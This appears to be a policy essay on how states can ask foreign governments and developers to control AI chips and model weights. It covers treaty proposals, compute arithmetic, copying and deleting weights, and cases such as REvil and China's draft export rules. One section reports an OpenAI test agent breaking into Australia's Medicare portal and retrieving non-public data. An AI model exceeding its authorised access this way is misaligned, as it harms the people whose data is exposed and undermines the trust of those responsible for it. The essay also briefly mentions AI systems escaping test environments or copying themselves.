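On 9 November 2026, ten days before the American rule took effect, France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names six governments that signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*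 includes Japan, which BetaKit does not list, among the first endorsers.

None of the five countries that the American rule singles out was among the six signatories. The American treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Sierra Leone attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so not everyone who attended signed.

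Under the commitments, AI companies promised to allow independent testing of their models, report serious incidents and build ways to shut their systems down. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, objects that voluntary promises have failed before when no regulator followed them up. He is probably right about enforcement, but the shutdown promise could still matter for a model that runs abroad, because a developer that can switch off its own system does not need the host state's help. The promise does not cover developers that have not signed, and in their case the host state's decision about the chips matters most.

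### Non-parties in the treaty proposals

Researchers who want a binding limit on AI have had to decide what to do about states that refuse to join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Unmonitored sites could have no more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

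Scher and colleagues think that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States alone paused, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries did. They would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure, impose sanctions and visa bans if necessary, and disrupt dangerous projects as a last resort. They expect nearly all states to join because of American and Chinese influence.

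Under *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, only parties could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Each party would also have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others to prevent such development in non-party states.

These clauses do three things, and the law treats each differently. Parties may promise each other not to sell chips to non-parties. The Montreal Protocol contained similar trade bans, which gave non-parties a reason to join. Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a rule that non-parties may not own chips cannot bind a state that has not agreed to it. Using force to disrupt a project on a non-party's territory would be lawful under the UN Charter only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The drafters would reply that a single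 superintelligence anywhere is as dangerous as a nuclear war. A government that believed this might well act first and argue about the law afterwards, but a host state that did not believe it would regard the action as an attack.

The draft's most useful precedent is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but for decades it has accepted intrusive inspections of its nuclear facilities by the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the United States. The draft suggests a similar arrangement for chips. But Taiwan stays outside such treaties because of its disputed status, and it depends on American protection. A state that stays outside because it wants to build advanced AI would be much harder to persuade.

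*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes, more pessimistically, that some capable states never join. In its hypothetical scenario, China and the NATO members agree to cap the computing power used in training. A non-signatory then obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal so that the signatories can leave in time to stay ahead. That is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date.

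The short notice period makes the agreement safer to join but also easier to leave. One determined outsider could end the agreement by starting to build a data centre, and a signatory that wanted to leave could use the construction as an excuse. Finke defends the short notice by arguing that states would not accept a limit they could not escape, and might break it if they felt trapped. Better monitoring would ease the problem. If signatories could learn of a planned data centre a year ahead, they would have time to put pressure on the outsider before anyone had to give notice.

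### What chips already delivered can do later

A host that receives no more chips can still train better models, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, training a model to the same capability needs about 1/6 of today's computation after one year and 1/36 after two.

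The American threshold is a useful example. An H100 can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. At 40 percent of that speed, 750 of them complete about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day. In 39 days they would pass the limit of 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose. In 156 days they would match the computation used for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about 4 × 10^24 operations. After two years of sixfold annual improvement, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in a little over four days.

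The delay from cutting off supply depends on how far the host's chips fall short of what it needs. If they can do only 1/k of the necessary computation in the time available, the wait in years is ln k / ln 6. The table also gives the wait if efficiency improves only threefold a year:

| The host's chips fall short by a factor of | Wait at sixfold a year | Wait at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
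| 36 | 2.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 | 3.9 years | 6.3 years |

The waits would probably be at least this long. The sixfold figure is an average over past models. The host also has to learn the new methods, which leading companies often keep secret, and some improvements may work only on large clusters. Even after training a model, a host with few chips could lack the computing power to run many copies of it.

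The value of the delay depends on the aim. If the requesting side wants to stay ahead, two years may be enough, because its own models will also have improved. If it wants to permanently deny a country a particular capability, cutting off chips only delays that country. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research on training methods as well as hardware. Even the 16 H100s that they would leave unmonitored could do about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. After two more years of improvement in training methods, those operations would achieve as much as about 7 × 10^24 do today, which is more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1.

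### Maintenance, software and power

Withholding spare parts would do little to limit the computing power of chips a host already has. Suppose the effective computing power of each working chip grows sixfold a year, while a tenth of the chips fail each year and can't be replaced. After two years, the host would have 81 percent of its chips left, but its total effective computing power would have grown 29-fold, compared with 36-fold if none had failed. Five sixths of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel out the sixfold improvement.

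Withholding maintenance is much more effective against chip factories, whose machines need constant servicing by the companies that built them. The American controls of October 2022 also restricted the help Americans could give advanced Chinese factories, even when no American product was involved, and American equipment makers withdrew their engineers. This is one reason Dutch and Japanese cooperation is so valuable. It can limit how many chips China makes in future, while a request to Malaysia concerns chips that already exist.

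Nvidia also supplies the software that most developers use to program its chips. It could refuse updates to a blacklisted data centre, but the installed version would keep working, just as Germany could still use the wolfram and ball bearings it already had after deliveries stopped. New models might run badly on old software, so the data centre would lose efficiency over time. Skilled engineers could make up some of that loss themselves.

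Cutting the electricity would stop a training run within minutes, but the host state or its power company usually controls the supply, so the requesting side would still need the host's cooperation. An outside government could cut the power alone only where the host imports much of its electricity or fuel, and doing so would also cut off homes and hospitals. Cutting power is the best means available to a host government that has decided to help. Its engineers can disconnect a single building, and it does not need to understand what the chips are computing.

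Finke mentions proposals for chips that would need a digital key to keep working, with several states each able to withhold one. The requesting side could then stop the chips as quickly as by cutting off their electricity, and without the host's help. This would not affect the millions of chips already installed. Buyers would also know about the lock before buying, and a government that feared a foreign shutdown might choose a slower Huawei chip without one.

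## Model weights held abroad

Cutting the power to a data centre stops a model from running there, but the weights remain on the disks, and anyone who has copied them can run the model elsewhere. A holder who hands over the weights can also keep a perfect copy. None of the earlier cases had this problem. A fugitive can be in only one country at a time, Sweden no longer had the looted gold once it had returned it, and a buyer cannot use a chip that customs officers have seized.

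### Copying and deletion

A model's parameters are the individual numbers in its weights. If a model has 2 trillion of them and each takes up one byte, the file is 2 terabytes, small enough for a portable drive. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer it in about 27 minutes. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice that it was copied.

Deletion is hard to prove because inspectors can confirm that a particular disk is blank, but not that the holder has no copy elsewhere. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that the holder has hidden a copy, and a 30 percent chance that their search would find it if so. If they find nothing, the chance of a hidden copy falls only to about 41 percent.

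A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and matching hashes show that two files are identical. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, describes how DoorDash, an American delivery company, uses hashes to validate the model files it runs. Inspectors could likewise search a data centre's storage for a known model's hash. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a holder could evade the search with a trivial edit or by encrypting the file.

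Control of model weights works better if it starts before anyone has copied them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every copy. They think one promising approach is to keep the weights inside one data centre with strong security and monitor that data centre closely. They also discuss limiting how much data can leave a group of chips, so that the chips can send out text but cannot join a larger training run. Such a limit would also slow the theft of weights. At 1 megabyte a second, a 2-terabyte file would take about 23 days to transfer.

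A developer could also encrypt the weights and keep the key in another country. Destroying the key would make every encrypted copy useless, which is probably as close to provable deletion as anyone can get. This method would fail if someone had extracted the weights while the chips were using them, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to stop a well-resourced state from doing that.

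### Three situations

What a requesting side can ask for depends on who has the weights:

| Who has the weights | Whom to ask | What to ask for | What counts as execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, in a foreign data centre | The developer, then the cloud firm, then the host state | Shut down the model and remove the files | The service stops, and storage records show no copy left at that site |
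| A thief | The host state's police, and cloud firms that might rent the thief chips | Arrests, seizure of machines, closure of accounts | People in custody and machines in police hands, though a copy may remain |
| Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model | The developer before release, then download sites, cloud firms and large users | Delay the release or, afterwards, stop offering and using the model | No release or, afterwards, a measurable fall in use |

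A developer that keeps its weights in a foreign data centre is the easiest to deal with. For example, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai offers its models through Amazon's cloud service. The developer can withdraw such a model, the cloud firm can close the account, and the host state can order the cloud firm to do so. All three have something to lose by refusing, and outsiders can see whether the service has stopped. But the developer almost certainly has another copy at home, so full compliance would remove the model from one country without destroying it.

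Stolen weights are much harder to recover. A thief has no licence or reputation to protect, so the requesting side needs the local police, as the Allies did in Spain. If the police seize the thief's computers, the host government then has the weights. The developer would have to trust that government to delete them, even if it was a rival that had spent years trying to build an equally good model.

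American politicians have also accused Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a bill that would have the American government identify the companies responsible and consider sanctions against them. A distilled model contains none of the original files, so asking for their return would make little sense. Sanctions would at least give other companies a reason not to copy models this way.

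### The arithmetic of many holders

Open-weight models may have thousands of holders. If each of *n* holders complies with probability *p*, and their decisions are independent, the probability that all of them comply is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

| Holders | All comply if *p* = 0.9 | All comply if *p* = 0.99 | *p* needed for a 90% chance that all comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 90% |
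| 5 | 59% | 95% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 99.8% |

If each of fifty holders independently has a 0.9 probability of deleting its copy of the weights when asked, the chance that all fifty will do so is about 1 in 200. On average, five would keep their copies. Most of the requests in the earlier cases probably had a lower chance of compliance than 0.9.

In practice, holders' decisions are rarely independent. If all fifty holders were companies in countries that followed the same powerful ally, they might nearly all comply or nearly all refuse, and the chance of complete success could be close to 90 percent. Whoever makes the request therefore benefits from persuading governments that others will comply. However, this helps only with identifiable holders, and a developer that lets anyone download a model generally doesn't know where the copies end up.

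### When partial compliance helps

Partial compliance is still useful if few holders can run the model. Suppose only five of the fifty have enough chips. The chance that all five comply is 59 percent, rising to 90 percent if the threat of losing their chip supply raises each holder's probability of complying to 0.98. The other 45 can do little with their copies unless they can rent chips. The requesting side should therefore concentrate on the few holders with large clusters and on the cloud firms that could supply the rest.

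The weakness of this approach is that running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The chips need enough memory to hold the weights, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. A 2-trillion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on 13 H100s. That is below the limit of 16 that Scher and colleagues would set for unmonitored sites. They put the price of 16 at about $500,000 in 2025, which a fairly small company or criminal group could afford. Their proposal would let people go on using existing models, so this weakness matters only to someone who wants to stop the use of one of those models.

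The value of partial compliance depends on how many copies of the model a harmful user must run at once. A hacker may need only one, so if 49 of 50 holders delete their files, the hacker can still use the fiftieth holder's. A government that wants to run hundreds of thousands of copies, for surveillance or research, needs many chips and is much easier to hold back. Delay can also help, because if a model is good at finding software flaws, each month in which few attackers have it gives other people time to repair those flaws.

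### How long states take to answer digital requests

Police already ask other countries for digital files, mostly as evidence. The traditional method is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain the evidence, usually under a treaty. This takes 10 months on average, compared with up to 120 days for a European Investigation Order, which judges in one EU country can send to another, according to the European Commission, as quoted by ComplexDiscovery. Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* attributes difficulties in obtaining this evidence partly to differing national procedures and the volatility of digital data.

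The EU responded by letting judges bypass the other country's government. Since 18 August 2026, a judge in one member state has been able to order a service provider's office or representative in another to produce data. According to CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* (2026), the provider generally has ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. These deadlines show how fast cooperation can be under the best legal conditions, since the order is binding and applies within a union of states. A request to a non-party carries no such deadline and is not backed by a court.

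European authorities had already been asking companies for data directly, mostly relying on the companies' willingness to help. The average success rate for a number of companies rose from 58 percent in 2018 to 76 percent in 2024, according to the SIRIUS Project's *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* (2025). Large companies can therefore become fairly reliable partners without a binding order, at least for routine requests that don't threaten their business.

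Evidence requests are also easier than requests about weights, because the investigator needs only one good copy and the provider can keep another. Speed also matters more for weights. At 27 minutes a copy, a thief could make about 18 copies of a 2-terabyte model in sequence within the EU's eight-hour emergency deadline, and in ten months the weights could be anywhere.

### Russia and the REvil hackers

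In January 2022 Russia carried out a request from the United States to act against the ransomware group REvil, although the two governments were on very bad terms. REvil broke into companies' networks, locked their files and demanded ransoms. In 2021 it used the servers of Kaseya, an American software provider, to spread its ransomware to thousands of companies. President Biden urged President Putin to act against such groups, and in June 2021 the two set up a channel between the White House and the Kremlin to discuss them. The Americans used this channel to give Russia information about individual hackers.

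On 14 January 2022 the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, announced raids on the cybercrime group REvil. Police detained 14 people and seized 426 million roubles, $600,000, 500,000 euros and 20 expensive cars. According to Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*, the FSB said it had acted on a request from American agencies, which had told it about the group's leader. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an American official welcomed the arrests and said one of the men was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The two countries had no extradition treaty, so the Americans expected Russia to try the men itself.

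Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks later, and the channel closed. Oleg Khramov, a Russian security official, says in Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025) that the White House unilaterally withdrew from the channel in March 2022. The American side told reporters that the group had not met since the invasion.

By May the prosecution had stalled. CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a 'dead end,' Russian media reports* (2022) cites Russian press reports that prosecutors could accuse the men only of using card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States. Russian officials complained that the Americans had not sent enough evidence. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy expert in Moscow, thought this explanation was plausible because none of the victims was in Russia, though it might look like an excuse.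 Singapore made a similar complaint about American help with its chip investigation. A requester that wants a foreign court to convict someone has to hand over its evidence, which it may be unwilling to do if the host is an adversary.

Eight of the 14 eventually came to court. Four received sentences of between four and a half and about six years in October 2024. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that a court sentenced the other four to five years in June 2025 and released them immediately for time served. Their case concerned stolen payment data, not the big ransomware attacks.

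This was partial execution on the four grades of outcome. Russia made the arrests but apparently convicted nobody for the attacks that had prompted the request. REvil had also shut down in 2021, so the raids probably did less to protect American companies than the announcement suggested. Russia's motive is uncertain. The American official insisted that the arrests had nothing to do with Ukraine but would not speak for the Kremlin, which had an obvious interest in looking cooperative at the time. Russia also had some legal duties under a 1999 treaty with the United States on mutual legal assistance in criminal matters.

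If the hackers had stolen model weights instead, the outcome would have been much worse for the Americans. The FSB would have had the hackers' computers, and one defendant's lawyer publicly suggested releasing the men to work for the Russian special services. Two months after the arrests, the Americans had no channel left through which they could have asked what had happened to the weights.

### China's draft export controls

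China is the home of most of the leading open-weight developers, and it is preparing rules that could let its government decide which weights leave the country. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the licence requirement would cover the weights and private source code of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

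- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some public measure, such as performance, safety or number of users.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had passed the second. The third is vague enough to cover many more, because rankings disagree and a model needs to do well on only one measure.

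A separate list would prohibit some exports outright. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville includes on that list AI systems that are very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying themselves.

Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. This reflects the fact that the government cannot recall weights already downloaded around the world. How the rules would treat future releases is less clear. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that exports involving open-source development would get "automatic licensing" and could go ahead once the exporter had registered them, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Colville thinks the main question is whether this will be extra paperwork or a new way to control the open-source industry. Even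 registration alone would give the government advance notice of a release and a chance to object.

The proposal also covers weights that a Chinese company keeps abroad. Installing a covered model overseas would count as an export, though a company that owned the site might get an automatic licence. Exporters have had to register since the day of the announcement, so Beijing may soon have a fairly good record of which foreign data centres hold its companies' best models. Other governments will not have that record unless China shares it.

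The draft would give a foreign government worried about a particular Chinese model a single office to approach, with the legal power to stop a release. The Dutch and Japanese governments had such offices when Washington asked them to restrict chip-making machines. But China's reasons for stopping a release overlap only partly with those of a foreign government. The spokesperson mentioned a danger that other countries also fear, that terrorists and criminals will acquire AI that can attack critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk adds that China has used the same list in recent years for goods such as rare earths, where its dominance gives it power over other countries. Beijing would probably expect something in return for refusing a licence at another country's request.

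The draft also shows that giving notice of rules may help companies avoid them. Because the draft exempts published models, companies have a reason to release large models before the rules become final. They could also design models with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

### Chinese models on American computers

The United States has much the same problem with Chinese weights within its own borders, where it has full legal authority. In April 2026, two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They started with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). They published their report on 20 November.

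The chairmen found that use was widespread but could not measure it. OpenRouter, an American service that routes requests to different models, sent 60 percent of its American traffic in August to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. According to Uren, the chairmen warned that such data could "drastically understate" the total, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines leaves no billing record. If the American government can't count the copies in its own country, it is unlikely to be able to check whether a foreign government has removed copies abroad.

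US lawmakers made 12 recommendations, which include banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The lawmakers also want a national programme to develop American open-weight models, but they did not propose that everyone delete the Chinese ones. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of Brookings says a general ban could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, because the models are freely available online. He prefers purchasing rules that discourage government suppliers from using them.

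Companies are hard to persuade to stop voluntarily, mainly because of price. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token, the small unit of text that developers charge by. Airbnb told the investigators that private models offered "limited flexibility", whereas it could adapt an open-weight model as it liked.

Even so, the investigation obtained something close to an assurance before any of its recommendations became law. Cursor told the committees that it planned to "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That plan falls well short of dropping them. Cursor also had other reasons to consider the change, since SpaceX had bought the company in August and develops its own Grok models, which Cursor has helped to train.

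Cursor built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Composer 2's weights are derived from Kimi's but not identical to them. A request to delete Kimi would have to specify whether it covered derived models like Composer 2, which a search for Kimi's hash would not find.

Large users are easier to reach than anonymous ones. Airbnb said it used Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States. A request to those few providers could stop Airbnb and many smaller companies from using the models, even though the weights would remain available online.

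### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

A government can only make a request about a model if it knows that something has gone wrong, and it may depend on a foreign developer to find out. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

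Documents that the government later gave to parliament show how long it took to learn of the breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the email to an address intended for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

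OpenAI caused most of the delay. It said it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm wastes the agency's time. But Australian staff confirmed the weakness within five days of the email, including a weekend, and could have started a month earlier if OpenAI had sent a short warning.

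The email described how the agent had got in and said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Australian staff could test the portal themselves, but they had to rely on the company for much else, such as what its agent had been trying to do. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct consequences minor. A late warning about stolen weights could do far more harm, because the police would miss the first hours, when every copy might still be on a few machines they could seize.

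OpenAI had no clear legal duty to tell Australia anything. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. It plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would require companies to report such incidents. A new regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

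Such a law should work fairly well on OpenAI, which has many Australian customers to lose. It would have much less effect on a developer that only publishes weights online and has no staff, property or paying customers in Australia. Australia would again have to rely on requests to influence that developer.

### Asking developers before release

The many-holders calculation is the best argument for approaching a developer before it publishes a model, when there may be only one holder. If each holder has a 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply falls to 0.5 percent once fifty have copies. The requesting side can also check compliance easily, because everyone can see whether the company has released the weights. The developer can still sell access to the model through its own servers, where it can block dangerous uses and withdraw the model if necessary.

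If ten developers could each publish a similar model, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of agreeing to withhold it, the chance that all ten would agree is 35 percent. Those making the request would have to repeat it for every new generation of models, as the number of companies able to build one grew. A refusal by one company would also make the others less willing to give up customers.

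A successful request would also mean losing the benefits of open release. Companies that use open models save money, can adapt the models to their own data and do not depend on a supplier that may raise its prices. The harm is often harder to specify. Uren finds the House chairmen's account of the security risks rather vague, and the chairmen themselves cautioned that ordinary evaluations might miss problems. A developer can reasonably refuse to withhold a product if nobody has demonstrated the danger.

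Chinese companies would also question the American government's motives. The chairmen complained about security and China's growing market share in the same report, so a request from Washington not to publish weights could look like an attempt to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper rivals. Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety either, since the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal.

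These objections are strong against a request to stop publishing open-weight models in general, but much weaker against a request to hold back a particular model after tests have shown that it can, for example, break into well-defended networks. Such a request could be for a delay of a few months, long enough for software companies to fix the flaws the model finds. China's draft already makes a similar distinction, since it would ban exports of the most dangerous hacking systems and automatically license much open-source work. If Beijing adopts the draft, a foreign government worried about a hacking model could ask China to enforce its own rule.
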